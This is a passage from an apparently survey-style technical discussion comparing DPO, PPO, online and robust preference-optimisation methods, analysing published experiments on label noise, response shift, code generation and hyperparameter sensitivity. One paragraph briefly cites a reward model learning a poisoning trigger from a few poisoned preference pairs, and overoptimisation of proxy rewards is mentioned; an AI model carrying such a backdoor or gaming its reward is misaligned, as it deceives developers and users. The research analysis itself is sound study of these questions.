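Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO could reach from a given preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss. The earlier three-answer example shows that DPO can also arrive at policies PPO could not reach. DPO is therefore vulnerable to every error in the learned reward that PPO can exploit, and to other errors as well.

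The proof covers only optimal policies and does not show which of them DPO training will find. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model overvalued some missing responses too, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect on the policy.

Xu and colleagues then tested response shift on a preference dataset of safe and unsafe answers, using two versions of Llama-2-7B. One had SFT on general instructions only. The other had further SFT on the dataset's safe answers, which brought its own answers closer to the data. In the table, helpfulness is measured relative to an existing model, and a lower harm score is better. Both scores come from evaluation models that were not used in training.

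| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO after general SFT | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO after general SFT | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

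The extra SFT raised DPO's share of safe answers by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1. PPO had almost no room to improve on that measure, but its harm score, which has no such ceiling, also changed much less than DPO's. Helpfulness rose by 2.78 points for PPO and 2.57 for DPO. DPO was therefore more sensitive than PPO to the starting model on safety but not on helpfulness.

The extra SFT also taught the model directly to give safe answers, so a smaller response shift can't explain all of the improvement. DPO was also sensitive to the choice of preference pairs. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised its share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised the share to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86.

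### Does fresh data close the gap?

Defenders of DPO can reply that these tests show a problem with the data, not the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls DPO appealing when another model wrote the responses, because the method does not rely on how they were generated. The DPO formula does accept any pair of answers, but that doesn't mean every source of pairs gives an equally good policy. The same paper notes that no theory guarantees how much a fall in the DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

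Iterated DPO replaces the fixed preference pairs with new ones each round. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, the current model generates new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled answers. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next round. As the table shows, iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful. It was also less helpful than ordinary DPO after the same SFT.

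The gap was narrower on Anthropic's dialogues. DPO's answers averaged 0.611 on an independent reward model, iterated DPO's 0.678 and PPO's 0.718, so training on fresh pairs closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared the answers, PPO beat DPO in 42% of cases and lost in 30%. Against iterated DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%.

Iterated DPO reduces response shift but, like PPO, relies on a reward model that may misjudge the new answers. These comparisons also change the source of the answers, the source of the labels and the reference policy at the same time.

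### Code generation

Xu and colleagues found the largest differences on programming problems, where test cases can check each answer. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterated DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the same tests labelled them as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that a model solved with at least one of five attempts.

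| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 |
| Iterated DPO | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 |

Iterated DPO did worse than SFT at every model size, while PPO helped only the two larger models. On competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.9% after SFT, 3.7% after iterated DPO and 9.1% after PPO.

CodeContests is a harder set of problems. A model trained with ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code fragments. Iterated DPO solved 3.2% of the test problems, SFT 15.2% and PPO 22.4%, each with 1,000 samples per problem, ten of which were run on the hidden tests.

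A severe response shift could have caused ordinary DPO to fail, because the recorded programs may look very unlike the model's own. Iterated DPO's poor result on APPS is harder to explain this way, since most of its answers should have been newly generated. For many problems, though, none of the five programs was correct, so the dataset's solution served as the chosen response. This brought the shift back on the problems that were hardest for the model. Many such pairs also paired a recorded solution with one of the model's own attempts, so the policy could learn to distinguish them by style as well as by correctness.

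PPO's lead on code depended on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and none of the three refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, the 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than with SFT or iterated DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogues, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

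The code results also don't measure PPO's main weakness, its vulnerability to errors in a learned reward model, because its reward came from the tests. They show that PPO can make better use of a nearly perfect signal than DPO does, but they don't show which method copes better when a reward model has to score unfamiliar programs.

### Training for the worst case

Some newer methods train the model to handle a shift in the test distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation defines a set of distributions close to the training data and minimises the loss on the worst of them. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to DPO at three levels: the mix of groups in the data, the prompts within each group, and the preferences between two answers.

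For groups, their method puts more weight on those with a high loss. For prompts, it alters each prompt's numerical representation slightly, in the direction that raises the loss most. For preferences, it assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could flip. If M is the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(M) + ρ × max(0, M)

This is the same as conservative DPO with an assumed flip rate of ρ when M is positive, and plain DPO when M is negative. The loss is smallest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05, so training no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit.

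The experiments compare only the DPO family and include neither PPO nor best-of-n. The baseline called GRPO is a version of DPO that protects the worst-off group and is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation. WDPO is an earlier robust method that treats the whole preference distribution as uncertain. The table shows how many preference pairs about emotional texts a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked correctly, first on ordinary test data and then with all three shifts combined.

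| Method | Ordinary test data | Combined shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 4.3 |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 0.7 |
| TPO | 87.0% | 85.3% | 1.7 |

TPO has the best score under the shift, and WDPO has the smallest drop. The shifts were mild. The prompt change replaced words with synonyms, and plain DPO lost only 1.3 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to what the models would write, as the overoptimisation experiments with DPO showed.

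Jian and Yang test generated answers on general benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ρ = 0.005, TPO raised the score for following precise instructions from 75.4 to 79.6. With ρ = 0, which removes the protection against flipped preferences, the score still reached 77.6, so about half of the improvement did not depend on that protection. Most other benchmark scores changed by less than one point.

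An online version comes from Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. It builds on REBEL, a method that samples two answers from the current policy and scores both with a reward function. REBEL then adjusts the policy so that the change in the answers' log ratio matches the difference between their rewards. The loss on a pair is

(g/η − (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))²

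where g is the log ratio gap between the new policy and the current one, and η sets the size of the step. This resembles IPO's squared loss, but the target depends on how much better one answer is, and the answers are fresh.

The robust version minimises this loss on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the data. Under certain assumptions, including linear rewards and good coverage, Sahu and Wells prove a bound on the squared error in the policy's parameters that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, compared with 1/√n in earlier analyses of robust DPO. They also report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods when the mix of preferences changes and when they test on Anthropic's dialogues without training on them.

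The protection such a method gives depends on how it measures distance. With KL or chi-squared divergence, the worst-case distribution can only reweight examples already in the data, because adding a new example makes the divergence infinite. Training against this distribution can prepare a model for more cooking questions only if the data already contain some. Wasserstein distance, which Jian and Yang use and Sahu and Wells offer as an option, also allows the examples themselves to change slightly. None of these distance measures corrects a reward function that is wrong about the new prompts. The online method learns from fresh answers but still relies on that function to score them.

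## Experiments that separate the algorithm from the data it learns from

Switching from offline DPO to PPO changes at least four things at once: the loss, the use of a separate reward model, the source of the responses (a fixed dataset or the current policy), and the amount of data and computation. If PPO is more robust to noisy labels, any of these could be the reason. Other methods combine the same features in different ways, so researchers can use them as controls.

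| Method | Loss | Separate reward model | Responses | Generation during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | imitation | no | fixed | none |
| Offline DPO, IPO, SLiC | contrast between two responses | no | fixed | none |
| DPO on reward-model labels | contrast between two responses | yes | fixed | none |
| Online DPO | contrast between two responses | yes | fresh | throughout |
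| Best-of-n cloning, one round | imitation | yes | sampled once | one round |
| Repeated reward-filtered fine-tuning | imitation | yes | fresh in each round | every round |
| PPO | policy gradient | yes | fresh | throughout |

Online DPO samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to a high-ranked and a low-ranked response. It combines PPO's use of a reward model and fresh responses with DPO's loss. DPO on reward-model labels keeps the fixed responses and replaces only the recorded labels with ones from the reward model. Reward-filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring responses, as best-of-n cloning does.

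### How much each component matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and PPO's training prompts. They started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 56.8 across six categories of skill.

| Component | Change | Effect on the average | Effect on particular skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | from 51.5 to 61.0 | truthfulness up to 12.7 above SFT |
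| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, on five datasets | +0.7 | coding +2.9, truthfulness −2.5 |
| Reward model | 13 to 70 billion parameters | +0.6 | school mathematics +5.0 |
| PPO's prompts | more mathematics and code | −0.3 to −0.7 | coding between −3.0 and +1.1 |

The figures for data and algorithm aren't strictly comparable, since one is the spread across 14 datasets and the other is an average difference between two methods. But PPO's largest lead on any single dataset was only 1.2 points. Both methods were also equally sensitive to the choice of data. Across the five datasets used for both, the best and worst averages were 6.3 points apart with each method.

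One of the five datasets, Chatbot Arena, resembles a robustness test. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who labelled its conversations generally preferred more toxic answers. Training on the 2023 version lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO's drop was about half as large, but it still achieved about five sixths of DPO's gain in following instructions, so it doesn't seem to have simply learned less from the same data. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were 0.2 points lower than DPO's on average. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points across all five datasets therefore comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data.

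The reward model's size mattered more for best-of-n than for PPO. Best-of-16 improved on the SFT model by 5.8 points with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with the 70-billion-parameter one. These gains are averaged over only the benchmarks that require long answers, so they are not directly comparable with PPO's. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the lowest PPO average of the four tested.

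New prompts helped only when the reward model could score the responses to them accurately. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 46% to 62% when it used prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with mathematical prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts.

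In these comparisons, PPO and DPO used the same labelled pairs, but PPO also trained on its own generations. The 0.7-point difference therefore combines the effects of the loss, the reward model and those generations.

### Fresh responses under the same loss

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the response pairs in four preference datasets. Offline IPO trained the policy directly on these pairs. Online IPO used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled new responses from the policy. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

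Online IPO reached a higher peak gold win rate than the offline method on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the experimenters tuned only the offline method. Fresh responses improved the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but both methods still overoptimised and their win rates eventually fell.

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap:

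| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Save all the online pairs, shuffle them and train offline | little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | only slightly better than SFT |
| Policies classify pairs less accurately than proxy models | Compare accuracy with win rate | proxy models are more accurate, but a policy's accuracy hardly predicts its win rate |
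| Contrastive losses cause the problem | Imitate the better of two responses instead | the gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | the gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test also helps to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the reward model. The shuffled pairs had the same responses and proxy labels as the online run, but the policy no longer trained on them at the stage when it would have generated them. Most of the online advantage disappeared, so for IPO, labels from a separate model were not enough to produce it. The responses didn't have to be exactly fresh, since performance held up under light shuffling and deteriorated only as the shuffling increased.

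When the policy instead imitated the better of two responses, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The order of the data thus seems to matter more for a contrastive loss than for imitation, possibly because part of each IPO update lowers the probability of the losing response, which achieves little if the current policy would almost never write it.

A developer can get some of this benefit offline by choosing responses close to the starting policy. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked better than pairs written entirely by later, stronger policies. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself.

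These experiments concern errors in a learned proxy, because the gold model's labels contained no added noise. They also used small models and evaluated only on prompts from the training sets.

### Pushing bad responses down

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separated fresh sampling from the negative gradient, the paper's term for actively lowering the probability of bad responses. PPO and DPO both do this, while imitation only raises the probability of good responses.

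Suppose each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that the softmax function converts into a probability. Imitating the chosen response lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's current probability. A contrastive step of the same size lowers the rejected response's logit by one unit. If the rejected response has a probability of 1%, the contrastive step lowers its logit 100 times as much as imitation does.

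Because a contrastive loss suppresses the rejected response, it trains the policy faster when labels are correct but does more harm when they are flipped and the rejected response is the good one. Imitation on flipped labels still trains the policy to write the bad response, but it barely suppresses the good one. This may partly explain why iterative label refinement coped better than DPO with a weak judge in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

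Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where the true reward depended only on response length. In one task, the shortest responses were best, but the reference policy rarely produced them. In another, the best length was the average length in the data. A third task again rewarded short responses, but they cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output.

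When the best responses were close to average length, all the methods performed similarly. On both tasks that rewarded short responses, online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, PPO and the imitation methods. The task with shortened data is a form of response shift, so online DPO and PPO can be compared directly under this perturbation, and PPO's loss gave no advantage.

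Length is a very simple reward, and Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. Iterated DPO performed worse than PPO in tests on dialogue and code by Xu, Fu and colleagues.

The length tasks also separate the effect of using recent responses from the effect of making more updates on each response. With the size of each update held constant, PPO learned more slowly when it sampled larger batches, because many of the responses were out of date by the time it used them. Reusing each response for eight updates did not hurt PPO. When the policy imitated its own best samples, two updates per response worked better than one, but many updates made performance worse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, which limits the influence of out-of-date responses.

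### How a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model trained on preference pairs cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs themselves, and the labels it assigns to fresh responses don't add any. Building on this observation, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same set of optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

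The theorem holds for any number of preference pairs, whether or not the labels are correct. A small, noisy dataset therefore cannot by itself explain the gap between PPO and DPO. The gap must also involve a difference in what the models can express, inexact training, or a tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and the DPO loss for every method. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair. Because the summaries came from the policy at the start of each round, this method lies between fully online DPO and DPO on reward-model labels.

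Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the experimenters shrank the preference dataset. Both methods used the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

More data for the policy does not explain the gap. Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate. Regularisation is also unlikely to explain the gap, since both methods used the same regulariser.

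Another test comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward model. The experimenters replaced the human pairs with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. Both trained on responses from the same model, and the main difference was whether GPT-4o or the reward model supplied the labels. Labels from the reward model therefore helped little here when the fixed responses already came from the starting policy. A round of online DPO did still help when it started from the offline DPO policy.

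Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If a good reward is a simpler function than a good policy, a network may need fewer examples to learn the reward. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In another, online DPO gave no improvement when the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the answer in the same order.

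Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible cause. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh responses add less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference summary has trouble learning the reward, so it would be a poor guide for any online method.

The reward model's advantage also appears before any policy training. Ordinary reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and chose better answers in best-of-n as n grew. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) traces this kind of gap to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens. The two kinds of reward model can share their data, loss and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. *Understanding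 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) argues theoretically that the two-stage approach can use limited data more efficiently, and supports this with experiments on small models.

If reward models do favour simple rules, their robustness should depend on the kind of error. Random flips follow no simple rule, so a reward model would tend to average them out. A trigger that reverses every label it appears with is a very simple rule, so a reward model could learn it from few examples. Earlier results fit this pattern: the reward model on Golden HH was robust to many random flips, while Rando and Tramèr's reward model learned a trigger from very few poisoned pairs. The two experiments used different data and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

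### What online DPO would show under label noise

If online DPO matched PPO on flipped labels, that would rule out PPO's loss as the reason for the advantage, but it wouldn't show whether the reward model or the fresh responses were responsible. A useful experiment therefore also needs DPO on reward-model labels. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Source of PPO's advantage under flips | DPO on reward-model labels | Online DPO |
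|---|---|---|
| The separate reward model | resembles PPO | resembles PPO |
| Fresh responses | resembles offline DPO | resembles PPO |
| PPO's loss | resembles offline DPO | resembles offline DPO |

A limited search found no study that used the same flipped preference pairs to compare PPO, online DPO, and DPO trained on reward-model labels. Recent label-flip experiments mostly compare offline losses. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and finds that cDPO and rDPO deteriorate more slowly than plain DPO, but still noticeably. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) covers online training, in which the current policy writes a list of responses. It proposes a loss that guards against errors in ranking those responses, but does not aim to explain PPO's advantage. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch,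 Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method closely related to DPO on reward-model labels.

The Golden HH results suggest that the reward model accounts for PPO's robustness to random flips, at least for ranking accuracy, because PPO's accuracy figures came from the reward model alone. With 40% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked 86% of test pairs correctly. If it did as well on the training pairs, using it to relabel them would cut the share of wrong labels from 40% to 14%. DPO trained on the relabelled pairs could then recover most of its lost accuracy, since it was far more accurate at 10% and 20% flips than at 40%.

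This estimate is probably optimistic, because the reward model's remaining errors would follow patterns, which DPO can learn more easily than random flips. The reward model may also have memorised some of the flipped labels it trained on. An experimenter can avoid the second problem by splitting the data in half and relabelling each half with a reward model trained on the other.

When the errors come from a learned proxy, the evidence suggests that the online advantage comes mainly from fresh responses. Tang and colleagues kept the proxy's labels but shuffled the data, and most of the advantage disappeared. PPO's advantage may therefore have different causes under different perturbations, and a control run with flipped labels would not show what happens when the reward model has a systematic bias.

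An experiment could also test the effect of fresh responses without a learned reward model. A gold model would label new pairs of responses from the current policy, and the experimenter would flip a fixed share of the labels. The online and offline runs would need the same number of labelled pairs, because otherwise the online method would have more labels as well as fresher responses.

The amount of training needs to match too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* measured the win rate of plain DPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the same method trained for two passes on clean labels:

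| Passes over the data | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Drop from 0 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% | 11.4 |
| Two | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 15.5 |

A second pass improved the answers at every flip rate, but it also increased the drop in quality as the flip rate rose. If an experimenter gave online DPO two passes and offline DPO one, the online method could produce better answers but look less robust because its quality dropped more, even if fresh responses made no difference.

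## Large benchmark sweeps over settings, seeds and model sizes

Developers choose the number of passes over the data, the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and often a sampling temperature, and each choice can change how well a method does. Results also vary with the random seed and the size of the model. If a modest change in any of these reverses the ranking of two methods, a comparison at a single setting is poor evidence about which one a developer should use.

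### Every method at its best settings

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the other used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. A reward model of the same size supplied the reward. For summaries, they also tried a fixed reward rule that combined ROUGE with a length penalty.

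The sweep covered 27 combinations for each algorithm: three learning rates, three weights on the KL term and three values of one algorithm-specific setting. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared answers from each algorithm's best runs, selected by reward and ROUGE, with the SFT model's answers to 200 prompts. The table gives the win rates against the SFT model for some of the methods.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
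|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n as the consistent leaders. The table supports this for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, but on the dialogues IPO was no better than SFT and finished behind PPO. PPO's win rate was almost the same on both tasks, so it looks robust to a change of task, even though the win rate itself looks mediocre.

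With only 200 prompts, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points between two methods. PPO trails DPO by slightly more than that on both tasks. The judge adds uncertainty, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, a policy whose answers were always better would win only 70% of comparisons, and a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 4. GRPO's 75% win rate is above that limit. Sampling error could explain the excess, but the judge may also be biased towards policies trained against a reward model from its own family.

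The DPO in this benchmark collected new preferences during training, so its high score is not evidence of how well offline DPO performs. The method labeled "Best of N" was best-of-n cloning with two, four or eight samples, and the benchmark did not include best-of-n at inference.

The choice of settings may also have hurt PPO's results. The third setting swept for PPO was the sampling temperature, at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The sweep left out batch size, advantage normalisation and slow updates of the reference policy, the three refinements that had greatly improved PPO's results on code for Xu, Fu and colleagues.

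The published settings are hard to reuse. DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best in every set-up at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the stated grid, so a lower one might have worked better. DPO's best regularisation weight on summaries was 0. The usual DPO loss is constant when β = 0, so this weight must be a different quantity.

The benchmark measures peak performance by scoring each method on its best run. A method that works at only one of the 27 settings gets the same score as one that works equally well at all of them. Choosing the best run even favours erratic methods. Suppose two methods have the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 5 points across the 27 runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best run will be about 2 points above average for the steady method and 10 points above for the erratic one.

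### Tolerance of poor settings

A developer who can do only a few training runs needs to know how a method performs at a typical setting. To study this, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used about 86,000 GPU hours in _A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO_ to compare DPO with SimPO and with LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the settings of each loss.

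The three methods scored about the same at their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the runs at the 75th percentile, which beat three quarters of the others with the same method. DPO's performance dropped more than that of the other two methods. It won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO at their best settings and 44.3% at the 75th percentile. That is a drop of only about three points on this measure, though they call DPO's drop sharp. More worryingly, many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model at all. Lowering β raised DPO's scores but also made them more variable.

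A percentile depends on which settings the experimenter tries. Ahrabian and colleagues tested SimPO with β between 1.0 and 2.5, close to the 2.0 to 2.5 that *SimPO* (2024) recommends, and found it robust within that range. But *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO is highly sensitive to β, because β controls both the size of the updates and how much the loss down-weights pairs that the model already separates well.

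The SimPO loss shows how a very low β can cause trouble. If g is the gap between the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

−log σ(βg − γ)

where γ is a target margin. The weight on a pair's gradient, apart from the factor β, is σ(γ − βg). Take γ = 0.5 and a pair that the model already ranks correctly with g = 1. With β = 2, the weight has fallen from 0.62 at the start to 0.18. With β = 0.1 it is still 0.60, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart almost as hard as before. SimPO can therefore tolerate changes within its recommended range and still fail well outside it.

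*SimPO* reports that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and greatly affects their scores. For example, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss without a reference policy. The learning rate from the original ORPO work, 8 × 10⁻⁶, significantly degraded the model's performance on mathematics. ORPO's best results came at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 16 times lower.

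Sensitivity to hyperparameters also depends on how much the model still has to learn. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between values of β and between learning rates. But its DPO runs began after nine passes of SFT on a task with two possible labels, so there was little left for DPO to improve. In other work, tuning β has been enough of a problem that *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several methods designed to reduce or remove the need for it.

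All of these sensitivity studies concern offline losses. Spangher and colleagues varied the temperature for PPO and REINFORCE and published the best values, but not the scores at the others, so we can't tell from their results whether PPO tolerates poor settings better or worse than DPO.

### Does the ranking survive a change of model size?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all using the same code and learning rate. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and the offline preference methods used pairs that the models had generated. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. KTO is an offline method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

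| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not reported | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Online reinforcement learning scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters, nine points above DPO. At 0.5 billion it was slightly behind, perhaps because the smallest model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. The lead also applies to only one version of the algorithm. Two other online versions, which work with whole responses instead of single tokens, reached 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, although Li measured those scores after the first of three passes. The core comparison did not include PPO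 or best-of-n.

SimPO went from worst to best between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li used full fine-tuning for the smaller models but LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, at 7 billion parameters. LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal, because SimPO got exactly the same score with both kinds of training at 3 billion parameters. However, Li could not run full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters to rule it out.

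The scoring rule is a more serious concern, because the scores above count an answer only if it has the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter model without further training solved 62.9% of the problems under a flexible rule that allows the answer to appear anywhere in the text, and 10.7% under the strict one. The next table gives the flexible scores. Those for the two smaller sizes come from earlier runs than the scores above.

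| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.3 | not reported | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | not reported | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible scoring rule, SimPO rises only from last to fourth of five, and DPO leads at 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion, SFT's apparent gain of almost 8 points becomes a loss of almost 19. The strict rule may still be fairer to SimPO at 7 billion, because flexible scoring can pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its answer. Under both rules, SFT leads the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and trails them all at 7 billion.

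SimPO's β setting weakens the result further. Li reports testing the DPO variants with each method's published defaults, but lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, at least 20 times lower than its designers recommend. SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models may therefore reflect that setting more than model size.

### Why the spread disappears on other tests

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. When Li tested the same models on MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap was 0.54 points, and on three tests of general reasoning it averaged 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

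A method's lead on GSM8K did not transfer to the other tasks, but the methods might still differ if a developer used them to train models on those tasks. On the general tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so no model had learned much that was relevant. The order on MATH, where SimPO came second and SGRPO fourth, means little because the sampling error on 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points for each method.

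Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) find in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that differences between offline losses emerge mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty and largely vanish on easier and harder ones. Methods can therefore look alike on a benchmark simply because it is too easy or too hard for the model.

### Random seeds

Li also found a bug that had made different seeds produce identical runs, because the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data always used seed 0. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the DPO runs had scored exactly 51.18%. After Li fixed the bug, DPO scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2% with three seeds. KTO ranged from 48.9 to 53.2%, which put it ahead of IPO with one seed and behind it with the other two.

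Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion parameters after the fix, so each method effectively has one run at that size. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points on 1,319 problems, where sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with different seeds differed by 4.0 points. The order of the top two methods at 7 billion parameters is therefore uncertain even under the strict rule.

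Seeds also matter when judging the claim that changing the loss is pointless. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

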